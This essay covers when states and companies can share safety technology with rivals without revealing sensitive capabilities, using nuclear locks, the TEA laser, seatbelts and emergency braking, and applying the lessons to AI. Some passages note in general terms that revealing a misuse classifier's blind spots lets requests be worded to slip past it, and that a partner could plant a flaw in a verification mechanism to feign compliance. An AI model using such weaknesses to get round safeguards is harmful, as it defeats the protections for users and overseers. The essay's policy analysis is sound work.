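# Sharing safety technology without revealing sensitive capabilities: nuclear weapons, cars and AI

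## What can leak when a safety measure is explained

A safety technology is a measure that lowers the chance of accidents with a dangerous system. States and companies develop such measures for themselves, but they sometimes have reason to want a rival to have them too, because a rival's accident can hurt them. Nuclear weapons are the standard case. An accidental detonation could spread fallout across borders, and some government might mistake it for an attack and retaliate. One might therefore expect nuclear states to share their best safety devices with one another freely.

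The United States has shared nuclear safety technology only some of the time. In the early 1960s it shared the basic design of a coded lock for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They write that the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration kept the same technology from China, and US officials later disagreed over whether to offer it to Pakistan. Some feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weaponry, and the same worry had decided the Chinese case, according to a press report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy.

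Governments and companies that build artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the parallel with the nuclear lock. The United States may want Chinese AI to be safer for its own protection, but it would not want to advance China's AI capabilities. The paper tentatively advises avoiding technical matters and discussing subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. This cautious rule would have excluded the lock described to the Soviet Union, which was itself a technical matter. A more precise rule requires knowing what the party explaining a safety measure (the sharer) stands to lose when another party (the recipient) learns of it.

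### Two nuclear devices

The coded lock is a permissive action link, or PAL. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public handbook, defines it as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, adds that operators must enter two different codes at the same time or close together, so that no single person can arm the weapon. A PAL guards against unauthorized use, such as by thieves or disobedient officers, more than against accidents such as fires and plane crashes, so it is a security technology.

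An environmental sensing device, or ESD, lets a weapon arm only after it has sensed the conditions of a normal flight to its target. The Department of Defense calls a device with this function a "trajectory sensing subsystem". It sits in the arming circuit and often uses accelerometers to detect that the missile or bomb is in flight. A warhead that burns in a hangar or falls off a loading cart doesn't go through those conditions, so it stays unarmed. A thief would also have to reproduce them to arm the weapon, so the Department of Defense credits the device with both safety and control.

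Devices of this kind help designers meet a US safety standard. If a weapon is in an accident before it has received the signals that enable it, the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a million.

### Harm from true information

What worried the American officials is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Someone who explains a lock honestly and correctly can therefore still be harmed by the explanation, and a better explanation may do more harm.

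Two of Bostrom's categories fit rivals closely. An enemy hazard arises when an enemy or potential enemy obtains information that makes it stronger and so more of a threat. A competitiveness hazard arises when a competitor learns something that weakens the sharer's position, even if the competitor bears no ill will. A company that explains a safety measure to another company mostly faces a competitiveness hazard, while a state that explains one to a rival state may face both. Whether a leak is a hazard also depends on whose side one takes, since a leak that harms one rival often benefits the other. Bostrom gives the example of police discovering a criminal's whereabouts, which is a hazard for the criminal but good for most other people.

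Bostrom's paper classifies the forms that dangerous information can take, from general ideas to detailed data. It does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Calling something an information hazard is therefore not in itself a reason to keep it secret. For a particular safety measure, one has to ask how explaining it could lead to harm, and four routes recur in the nuclear and AI cases.

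### Four ways to lose by explaining

The recipient may learn how to build something more powerful. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, calls this proliferation, meaning the spread of information about how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use capability. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Developers use RLHF to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions, and so more useful for almost any purpose. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a technique with a capability externality, a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety work. A developer that explained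 its RLHF methods so that a rival's model would behave better might also improve the rival's product.

A leak can cause two different losses. The rival may catch up with the sharer, or the whole field, including the sharer, may advance. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the two, which is useful because a sharer who worries only about its lead will overlook the second. If every developer's models become more capable at the same pace, accidents may get worse for everyone even though nobody's lead shrinks. Similarly, Bostrom argues that a country far ahead of its enemies in military research may do better to advance slowly, since its discoveries leak and it can end up facing its own inventions in a war.

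Explaining a safety measure can reveal what the sharer's system can do, even if the recipient learns nothing about how to build one. IAPS calls this unintended capabilities disclosure and treats it separately from proliferation. For example, the settings of a nuclear sensing device have to match the flight of a particular delivery system. An engineer who explained them with the real numbers would reveal something about how the missile accelerates, but could explain the principle without doing so, as the Department of Defense does in public. In AI, the corresponding risk comes from discussing capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, often on dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer networks. If a developer tells a rival that it had to write harder hacking tests because its newest model passed all the old ones, the rival learns roughly how capable the model is at hacking,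 though not how to build it.

Refusing to discuss something can also reveal information. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A delegation that talks freely about nine kinds of test but declines to discuss a tenth gives its hosts a hint about where to look.

Evaluations can also leak by the first route, because a good test needs elicitation, which means techniques for drawing the best possible performance out of a model. Without them, a tester may conclude that a model is harmless when it was only prompted badly. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which significantly improved language models' performance on many tasks and which some developers have since written into their models' standing instructions. A tester who shared such a technique to make safety tests more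 accurate would also have immediately made the recipient's models more capable. The test itself can also help anyone trying to produce the dangerous ability, because they can use it to measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues expect far less trouble from tests for false or biased content than from tests of a model's skill at cyberattack.

A third kind of loss is that explaining a safety measure can weaken the sharer's own defences. Bostrom illustrates how an adversary can use information with a burglar who knows where the money is and when the owners will be back. An AI developer often needs to protect a misuse classifier, a program that screens requests to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks those that look harmful. If the developer explains which signs the classifier picks up and which it tends to miss, a reader can word a request to get past it. Even if the recipient has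 no wish to attack anybody, its employees may tell someone who does, or an attacker may break into the computer that holds its notes.

How much an explanation gives away depends on where the secret lies. US warheads contain switches called stronglinks, which open the way to the firing system only when they receive a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Any other pattern locks the switch in a safe state. The Department of Defense publishes all of this, and adds that a person must enter the pattern that signals human intent, because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The department does not publish the patterns themselves, so a reader can understand how the switch works without being any closer to operating one. Publication does not prove that the information is harmless, but it does show that a government with every reason for caution thought it could explain the principle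 without revealing the secret. The two cannot be separated as neatly for a classifier, because its weak points are part of how it works, and an attacker who knows them does not need a secret code.

Bucknall and colleagues see the same difficulty in protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. They think rivals could work together on security standards for weights, as long as each organization keeps its actual security measures confidential and the joint work does not expose weaknesses in existing systems.

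The last of the four dangers is that working together on a safety measure may give a hostile partner access that lets it do things it could not have done from outside. It might plant a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides are going to use, or turn shared computers to other purposes. Bucknall and colleagues describe a particularly awkward case in which two states jointly develop a mechanism for checking that each keeps an AI agreement, and one of them builds in a flaw that later lets it feign compliance. They suggest developing such mechanisms in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. This danger is not strictly an information hazard, since the damage comes from what the partner does rather than what it knows. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate. For example, an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips also sees its security systems on the way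 in.

Bucknall and colleagues also list four risks, but they count a general advance in AI and a rival's relative gain as two, and group everything sensitive that a partner might learn about other strategic technology under one heading. They do not claim that their list is complete. When judging a single disclosure, it helps to separate what it reveals about a system's abilities from what it reveals about how to get past the system's safeguards, because a sharer can often reduce one without affecting the other. For instance, if a developer described the weaknesses of a classifier it had since replaced, a rival would learn little about the developer's current defences but might still learn which abilities the developer had thought worth guarding.

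### What the recipient gives away

The recipient of help with a safety measure is also at risk, because it usually has to disclose information too. A state that wants advice on fitting a lock to its warheads has to reveal something about how they arm. The adviser may then learn how advanced the weapons are, or how to disable them. Recipients may also worry about giving the adviser access to their weapons. According to the report that Arms Control Wonk quotes, Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch".

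AI developers would face the same choice over interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal computations produce its answers. A developer can read about interpretability methods without revealing anything. But if it wants a rival's experts to apply them to its own model, it may have to give them access to the model's internals, which are among its most valuable assets. Joint testing can raise a milder form of this problem because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, the partners may need privileged access to both the models and the systems used to test them.

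Even when one side is willing to share a safety measure, the offer can fail because the recipient will not describe what needs fixing or does not trust what it would receive. A general explanation that requires no questions about the recipient's system reduces much of this risk for both sides, but the recipient must then adapt the measure to its own system without help.

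## Theory: why a seatbelt is easier to explain than automatic emergency braking

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether nuclear states help rivals make their weapons safer depends on the technology as well as on political will. An engineer can explain some safety measures in a few sentences that give the recipient all it needs. For other measures, a general explanation is of almost no use, and specialists need long discussions in which they may have to describe much more than the measure itself.

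### Integration, tacit knowledge and trust

Ding starts from complexity, by which he means how many connections a safety measure has with the rest of the system it protects. A padlock on a storeroom has almost none, while a sensor that has to measure a missile's motion, pass a signal to the arming circuit and survive the same heat and shocks as the warhead has many. Integration would be a clearer name, since "complexity" could also mean the number of parts, which would rank measures differently. A wristwatch, for example, has many parts but fits any wrist.

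When a safety measure has low integration, the recipient can take the general principle and work out the rest alone, because it knows its own weapon and needs to know very little about the sharer's. A highly integrated measure isn't useful until someone has adapted it to its new host, and it can fail at any connection. The engineers who built the original know which connections gave trouble, but much of their knowledge is tacit, which means people learn it by working with those who have it, not from documents. The recipient therefore needs meetings, visits and answers to many questions.

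Those conversations also reveal details of both sides' systems. An engineer can hardly explain why a sensor sits where it does without describing what surrounds it. Ding concludes that countries can transfer complex measures only where their engineers already trust each other. Engineers who have worked together before have some idea of what the other side will ask and what it will do with the answers. Even enemies can share simple measures, because their engineers don't need to have worked together.

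On Ding's theory, a government may share one safety device with a rival but not another. If political will alone decided the matter, one would expect it to share every device or none. A transfer that both governments want may also fail because their engineers have never met. Ding tests the theory on four cases of nuclear assistance. RAND similarly concludes from the nuclear lock that a record of contact between subject experts can be critical to later cooperation.

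### What the laser builders could not learn from paper

Evidence from outside the nuclear field also supports the claim about tacit knowledge. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociological study, followed the spread of a new gas laser from Canada to Britain. The TEA laser was more powerful than earlier models because it ran at a higher gas pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in early 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in 1970. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members and looked at their equipment. He later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

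The laser suited his purpose because it either worked or did not, so anyone could tell whether a laboratory had learned to make it. It was also fairly cheap and simple. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the basic version could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was already considerable. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked in one. Collins counted twelve links through which the skill spread, four of which involved people moving for a long period. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

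In Physics Today's *Q&A*, a much later interview, Collins explained one of the obstacles. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire can be. People working from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long and gave it too much inductance (resistance to a change in current) for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working model knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

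Other laboratories took too much care over something unimportant. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

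Even if the source laboratories had been more open, they could not have passed on every important detail, because they did not fully understand their own lasers. A member of the original Canadian laboratory noticed that a laser elsewhere depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then considered insignificant. He said he noticed this only because of his previous experience.

Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose, however. Another member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always includes enough to show that the work succeeded, but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Laboratories often answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which kept secret anything a visitor didn't think to ask about. One scientist said that he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins also mentions a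 later article that was unusually complete, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group still telephoned its authors before following it, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins's study therefore shows that people needed personal contact, but it can't show how much of what they learned was impossible to write down rather than just left out.

The study also complicates Ding's last step, about trust. British university laboratories mostly did not help each other, even after Collins had told them who else was working on the laser, and he attributes this mainly to competition. The one laboratory that helped everybody was a government defence establishment, which he calls Grimbledon. It was well ahead of the universities and had ample resources, so he thinks it had the least to fear from sharing. If he is right, a large lead can partly substitute for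 trust, and a state confident of its lead might explain an integrated measure to a rival it does not trust. This evidence is limited, because the study covered only seven laboratories and none of them was preparing for war with another.

Nuclear weapons are closer to Ding's subject. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) found from the historical record and weapons designers' recollections that tacit knowledge seems crucial there too. They conclude that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. A country that later wanted them would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

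Their evidence concerns whole weapons, not the safety devices inside them, so it supports Ding only indirectly. Given this evidence, a safety measure built deep into a warhead probably depends on experienced people, as the warhead itself does, but the evidence does not show how large this obstacle is compared with others. Dennis takes up that question in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in an American intelligence journal. Besides know-how, he lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site among the things a new nuclear state needs. A state that already has nuclear weapons has all of these, so when it receives help with a safety device, know-how is likely to make up a larger share of what it still lacks than it would for a new nuclear state.

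Tacit knowledge also protects the sharer. A rival that obtains a written description of an integrated safety device may be unable to copy the device, just as a laser builder could not copy a laser from a journal article. Follow-up conversations are riskier for the sharer, but the recipient needs them to make the device work.

### A seatbelt on two pages

Ding illustrates integration with two car safety measures, of which the seatbelt is the simpler. A designer may need to explain very little about a seatbelt, as with Volvo's three-point belt. Its designer, Nils Bohlin, had previously worked on aircraft ejection seats.

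A French inventor patented a seatbelt in 1903, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA). In *Safety belt*, Bohlin told the US patent office that 1950s belts with both a chest strap and a hip strap put much of the load on the back of the seat. Even in a slow collision, the seat back could bend forward or the seat could tear loose from the floor. The straps also pressed down on the wearer's spine.

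He solved this by anchoring the belt to the car instead. One anchor is on the car's body, behind the wearer at shoulder height, and two are on the floor, one on each side of the seat. A single strap runs from the shoulder anchor across the chest to the floor on the other side, passes through a fitting there, and returns across the hips to the floor below the shoulder anchor. The fitting is also the buckle, so the wearer can fasten the chest and hip sections with one movement. The patent covers the whole arrangement in only two claims, the statements that define what an inventor owns.

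An engineer who has read that description knows nearly everything new about the belt. To fit it, a competitor needs strong anchor points in the right places on its own car, and it already knows that car. Volvo does not have to reveal anything about its engines, brakes or next model.

Volvo patented the belt, though the popular story that it let other carmakers use it for free may be true. Bohlin applied for a patent in Sweden on 29 August 1958 and in the United States on 17 August 1959. The American patent, granted on 10 July 1962, names Volvo as its owner. Iowa DOT (2024), the transport department of the American state, is therefore wrong to say that Volvo left the belt unpatented because it could save lives. It also says that Volvo let all carmakers use the belt for free. Harness IP's *On July 10, 1962, U.S. Patent No. 3,043,625 issued to Nils Bohlin*, a note by a firm of patent lawyers,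 says that there was a patent but that Volvo made the invention freely available to other makers. This is a later account, and the patent can't be used to check it, because a patent records who owns an invention, not what the owner charges for its use.

A patent is a public document that has to describe the invention, so Volvo explained its belt to every competitor in the world, whatever it charged them for a licence. Revealing how an invention works is a different loss from having it copied. Bostrom calls the risk that another firm obtains one's intellectual property an intellectual property hazard, and lists patents among the ways firms guard against it. A patent can stop a competitor from selling a copy but not from learning how the invention works, and no patent would restrain a rival state's weapons laboratory.

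Even the belt was slightly harder to pass on than its two claims suggest. Bohlin (1981) describes its spread in *Refinements of Restraint System Design*. He writes that Volvo made the belt standard in the front seats of its Scandinavian cars in 1959 (the German patent office gives 1958, the year he gives for a simpler diagonal belt in Volvo's sports models). Several other manufacturers then sold three-point belts with the buckle on an extra piece of strap, whereas Volvo fixed it to the car at a low point beside the hip. The extra strap made the belt easier to install but let the buckle ride up, so in a crash the hip strap could slide off the pelvis onto the soft abdomen. Researchers reported frequent and serious abdominal injuries.

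The published patent showed where the buckle belonged, but it did not convince everyone that the position mattered. Bohlin estimated that Volvo's investigators had studied some 50,000 accidents, about half of them with belted occupants. He reported few or no abdominal injuries from Volvo's own design, and only minor ones. He worked for Volvo and was defending his own invention, so his comparison with competitors deserves some caution. Still, it suggests that a sharer who wants a simple measure to work elsewhere should explain the reasons for the design and what goes wrong when it isn't followed. Accident statistics of this kind reveal little about how to build a better car.

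### The hard part of automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. Its central calculation is simple. The time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, which is how fast the gap is shrinking. If a car is moving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary car 28 metres ahead, the time to collision is about two seconds.

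The system also has to calculate the car's stopping distance. A car that brakes steadily stops in a distance of v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. Very hard braking on a dry road gives a deceleration of 8.8 m/s², about nine-tenths of the acceleration of gravity. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the stopping distance is therefore 13.9²/17.6, or about 11 metres. Without braking, the car would cover those 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, so the system has to start braking at least 0.8 seconds before the expected impact.

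In practice it needs longer, because the software takes time to decide and the brakes take time to build up pressure. A total delay of 0.3 seconds would add about 4 metres. At 100 km/h, the stopping distance quadruples to about 44 metres and the warning time needed doubles to about 1.6 seconds. Both figures are higher on a wet road, where the tyres grip less well.

A carmaker could give all of this to a competitor without losing anything, since it is school physics. But the formulas need an object's distance and speed, so the car must first detect the object. Engineers call this part of the problem perception, and it takes most of the skill. A metal sign above the road can return a radar signal much like that of a stopped car. A pedestrian may step out from behind a van, or be wearing dark clothes at night. If the system brakes at every doubtful signal, it will sometimes stop when the road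 ahead is clear, and the car behind may run into it. If it waits until it is certain, it may brake too late.

A self-driving car needs the same skill, because it also has to detect and identify objects, follow their movement and predict where they will go next. If a company taught a competitor to recognise pedestrians reliably enough for emergency braking, it would also be teaching the competitor part of how to build a self-driving car. In AI safety work, this side effect is called a capability externality. Details of the braking system's blind spots would also be sensitive, because someone could use them to design an obstacle that the car ignores or a harmless object that makes it stop.

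Emergency braking is also highly integrated. It uses cameras and radar, acts through the brakes, and has to yield when the driver steers to avoid a crash. To adapt it to another company's car, the engineers would need to know where that car's sensors are, how quickly its brakes respond, and how the sensors and brakes communicate. They would also need practical knowledge of which false alarms occur on real roads. Ding's theory therefore predicts that two companies would find this measure far harder to share than a seatbelt.

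### Sharing the test without the design

Regulators have nonetheless spread emergency braking through the car industry without making companies explain their systems to each other. They publish what a car must do and how they will test it, and leave the design to the manufacturer.

UN Regulation No. 152, in force since 2020, is an international standard of this kind for cars and light vans. In the original version's test, a car approaching a stationary car at up to 40 km/h must avoid hitting it. At higher speeds it must slow down enough to soften the impact. For example, a passenger car approaching at 60 km/h may hit the target at no more than 35 km/h. The approach begins at least four seconds before the expected collision, to give the system time to detect the target. In another test, a child-sized dummy crosses the car's path at 5 km/h. Manufacturers may use radar, cameras or both, with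 any software they choose.

The US road safety agency issued a stricter standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, in 2024. It requires new cars to avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (about 100 km/h), and to detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight. The agency gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade association of carmakers in the United States, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. It had argued that cars could not reliably meet the no-contact requirement with available technology. The challenge put both the deadline and the speeds in doubt, but each company can still read the requirement and work out how to meet it without seeing a competitor's software.

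The seatbelt spread partly in the same way. Sweden's first belt regulations, in April 1958, specified a crash test. A falling weight pulled a cart carrying a seat and a 132-pound dummy up to 25 mph, and the cart then hit a barrier and stopped within three inches. From 1966 the regulations also required that the straps not change position under load, which Bohlin writes in practice eliminated the belts with the loose buckle. This requirement reflected Volvo's reasoning, and manufacturers now had to meet it even if they had not followed that reasoning.

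A recipient that gets only a requirement has to do the engineering itself, and may fail. The requirement can also be wrong. When Sweden first regulated retractors, the reels that let a belt move freely and lock it in an emergency, it required them to lock when someone pulled the strap with an acceleration of 0.6 times that of gravity (0.6 g). Belts then kept locking while people were putting them on. After the public complained, the authorities raised the threshold to 2 g.

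A more serious weakness is that a product can pass the test and still fail on the road. In many countries the test brought a retractor up to the required acceleration over 40 to 50 milliseconds. Bohlin pointed out that acceleration builds up over 100 to 200 milliseconds in emergency braking but over very few milliseconds in a head-on crash, and he doubted that one test could cover both. He was more concerned that retractors not fully fit for real accidents would be approved than that good ones would fail the test. Anyone who shares a test should therefore say which conditions it leaves out, although in some fields explaining a test's gaps would also show people how to cheat it.

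RAND's advice to avoid technical matters has a similar aim, but the car regulations include extensive technical detail about speeds, targets and distances while revealing almost nothing about how any particular car detects what is on the road.

### When a simple idea is the secret

The two car examples make Ding's theory persuasive, but they differ in more than one way. Explaining automatic emergency braking takes long discussions that also reveal valuable skills, while explaining a seatbelt takes little discussion and reveals nothing valuable. The examples therefore cannot show whether long discussions are dangerous in themselves. In other examples, the length of the discussion doesn't match how much it reveals.

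The seatbelt retractor was difficult to get right. According to Bohlin, governments and manufacturers spent many years in international talks about how sharply it should lock and how to test it, while engineers kept refining it. But a company could take part in this work without revealing anything important about its other products.

The opposite case is more worrying for a sharer, because a short explanation can give away a great deal. Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for danger that comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, even without the details. His example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, an idea that he says may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Sometimes a rival needs even less, because proof that something is possible makes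 others more likely to try to repeat it.

Ding's theory deals best with data hazards. When engineers discuss how to fit a safety device, they risk revealing details of the system around it. More details come up when the device has more connections to that system, so integration is a fair guide to the danger. It is a poor guide when the secret is a principle, because one sentence may be enough to reveal it. In AI, for example, people could use the instruction to "think step by step" without visiting another laboratory.

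The laser study also shows that skilled competitors can solve difficult engineering problems and still miss a simple idea that a colleague could have told them in a minute. The first TEA laser used a row of pins facing a bar, an idea Collins describes as very simple in retrospect. Its inventors went ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. A more complicated design followed. Grimbledon and a French laboratory built the complicated kind no more than six months after the Canadians, but the simpler idea seems not to have occurred to them.

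A bare idea can do harm even when building the technology takes tacit knowledge, as it did with the laser, which nobody built from written sources alone, and as MacKenzie and Spinardi argue it does with nuclear weapons. The harm depends on whether the recipient is, in Bostrom's words, "suitably prepared". An idea narrows people's search, but they still have to acquire the know-how. An inexperienced group may never manage that, but a rival with its own laboratories and experts can. An idea is therefore most dangerous in the hands of the recipients closest to the sharer in skill, who are often the same rivals whose accidents the sharer most wants to prevent.

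Laser enrichment of uranium, a method of making nuclear fuel that could also serve a weapons programme, raises both hazards. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* asks whether a company planning a commercial plant could keep the details of its process secret for decades, and whether the sight of a profitable plant would inspire other states to develop the technology themselves. Perfect secrecy about the details would protect against theft of the design, but it would not keep other states from trying to develop their own, since everyone would know that the plant worked.

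A requirement can reveal information even when it contains no design. A regulator that demands a certain level of performance suggests that it thinks that level is possible. With cars this is harmless, and even useful, because it encourages companies to try. With a dangerous technology, a state that proposes a test for an unfamiliar ability may alert its rivals that the ability is worth looking for. Bostrom calls a related risk an attention hazard. Pointing to an especially potent idea can increase the danger even if the idea is already public, because an adversary would otherwise have to search through countless possibilities. An explanation that contains only published information can therefore still reveal something sensitive through which facts it includes.

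## Historical cases: nuclear locks described to the Soviet Union, withheld from China and Pakistan

Ding tests his theory on American decisions about sharing coded nuclear locks. American officials described such a lock to the Soviet Union, but their successors refused to help China and Pakistan with them. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and took part in many of the events, gives a somewhat different account of the Chinese case in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026).

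### The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963

The Soviet Union learned about the earliest and simplest type of American lock (permissive action link, or PAL), called Category A. It was an electromechanical switch in the line that carried the arming signal, and it closed only when an operator entered the correct short number. Someone with tools and time might have bypassed it, but it would at least have delayed a soldier acting on his own.

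The United States developed the lock mainly to stop its allies from using American bombs without permission. In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, later recalled pressing for a lock after the trip. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

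American officials had two reasons to tell Moscow about the locks. A Soviet officer who fired without orders could start a war that neither government wanted, so the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. Soviet leaders also feared that West Germany might gain the use of American weapons, and news of the locks might reassure them. They only had to believe that the American locks existed to be reassured, but Soviet weapons would become safer only if Soviet engineers built their own locks.

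The Americans were able to describe the locks to the Soviets without having to show anyone a weapon. A magazine article described the locks in 1961. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 1963 Americans raised the subject with Soviet counterparts in Chicago and at Pugwash, a series of informal meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

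This was enough because the idea was simple. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, remarked that a child could grasp the mechanics. The Americans could leave out the codes, the wiring and the protections against tampering, because Soviet engineers could design their own. The Soviets didn't have to tell the Americans how their weapons worked either. The description would also have been little help in attacking an American lock, since a Soviet agent would first have had to get hold of an American weapon.

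There is good evidence that the Americans explained the lock but only weak evidence that the Soviet Union adopted locks as a result. The American accounts show what the speakers hoped to achieve, but only a Soviet record of somebody hearing the description and acting on it would show that they succeeded. Later Soviet locks don't prove much either, because the Soviet leadership kept its armed forces under close political control and had its own reasons to want a lock. The lock was safe to explain because it was simple, so Soviet engineers could also easily have thought of it themselves. The case is therefore better evidence that an explanation can do little harm to the country that gives it than that it makes a rival's weapons safer.

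### What changed between Category A and Category F

By the 1990s American engineers had developed much more elaborate locks, up to Category F. A Category F lock uses a twelve-digit code and shuts itself after a limited number of wrong attempts. It also accepts more than one code, so commanders can release some weapons without releasing others.

A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds, with no limit on attempts, would get through all of them in about 28 hours. A twelve-digit code has a trillion combinations, and the limit on attempts makes guessing hopeless. Knowing this doesn't bring anyone closer to opening an American weapon.

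A thief who can't guess the code will try to bypass the lock, for example by sending the arming signal directly to the parts behind it. Designers prevent this by building the lock deep into the warhead, so that anyone who tries to reach it will probably ruin the weapon. As with any highly integrated measure, an American engineer could hardly teach this without describing the surrounding parts, and would also have to discuss which kinds of attack the lock withstands.

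Such a conversation could reveal something about American warheads and could also teach the recipient how to defeat the locks on them. According to Ding, American officials worried about the second risk with China. Both risks were small for Category A, which the United States had discussed in public for decades.

### China's request came before the 1990s

Ding dates the Chinese case from 1990 to 1999, but according to Hecker, China had asked for help with PALs, and the United States had refused, almost a decade earlier. In 1982 Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who had pressed for the first American locks, visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, as a private citizen. Chinese specialists asked him many questions about the American weapons programme, and he said he told them very little, but he took their request for help with PALs back to Washington. Officials at the Department of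 Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

Hecker takes this story from an interview Agnew gave many years later, so the wording of the request and the refusal may not be exact. If the story is right, the first reason for refusing was legal and unrelated to the lock's complexity. The story doesn't specify what China wanted, but the general idea of a coded lock had been public for twenty years, so the Chinese specialists were probably asking for engineering help.

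They had reason to want it. In a May 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues described what they had gathered about Chinese weapons. China had built them mainly to be reliable, and it depended on careful handling to prevent accidents. The weapons did not appear to be one-point safe. A one-point-safe weapon produces no significant nuclear explosion if the high explosive around its core goes off at any single point. China also appeared not to use insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.

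Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* reports that other American visitors also found neither safety nor weapons security near the top of China's nuclear priorities. Their hosts did not regard terrorism as a threat. They entrusted the weapons to guards they considered politically reliable, though a lock would have provided protection if a guard proved unreliable.

### Who made the nine visits

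Ding's evidence of contact in the 1990s includes nine visits to Chinese nuclear facilities, which he attributes to "U.S. nuclear weapons scientists". Coll (2001) reported in *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* that one man, Danny Stillman, who was both a weapons scientist and an intelligence analyst, made nine trips between spring 1990 and summer 1999. Stillman saw nearly all of China's secret nuclear weapons facilities, recorded the programme's history from its leading scientists and collected the names of more than 2,000 people who worked in it. The Federation of American Scientists calls him a former Los Alamos intelligence officer and says he learned more about the Chinese weapons complex than any other American.

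The nine trips are therefore poor evidence of growing trust between engineers. Ding reports that the Chinese feared the exchanges were a way to gather intelligence. Stillman's list of names suggests the fear was reasonable, but China still let him in. Hecker writes that the first group, in June 1990, had five members, and that the Chinese knew three of them came from American intelligence analysis. The other two were a married couple, both weapons scientists.

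These trips were only part of the contact, however. Hecker describes visits in both directions, beginning well before 1990. In June 1988 five scientists from the Chinese weapons programme came to Los Alamos, among them Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Another Chinese group toured the three main American weapons laboratories in February 1994. Hecker went to China in March and October of that year, the second time with four colleagues, and found his hosts candid and curious.

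Hecker thinks that China's scientists came more to learn how American laboratories organized research than to collect facts about particular weapons. He argues that knowing how to run a good laboratory remains useful long after such facts go out of date. If he is right, keeping drawings and codes secret would not have prevented the most valuable transfer. That transfer took place largely in the open, through physics research and years spent at American universities, and safety talks would have added only a little to it.

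### Washington limits the exchange

In October 1994 the Chinese scientists told Hecker that they were particularly interested in working together on the safety and security of the weapons themselves. He recommended this to the Department of Energy as one of four subjects for cooperation, along with basic science, converting defence work to civilian use, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

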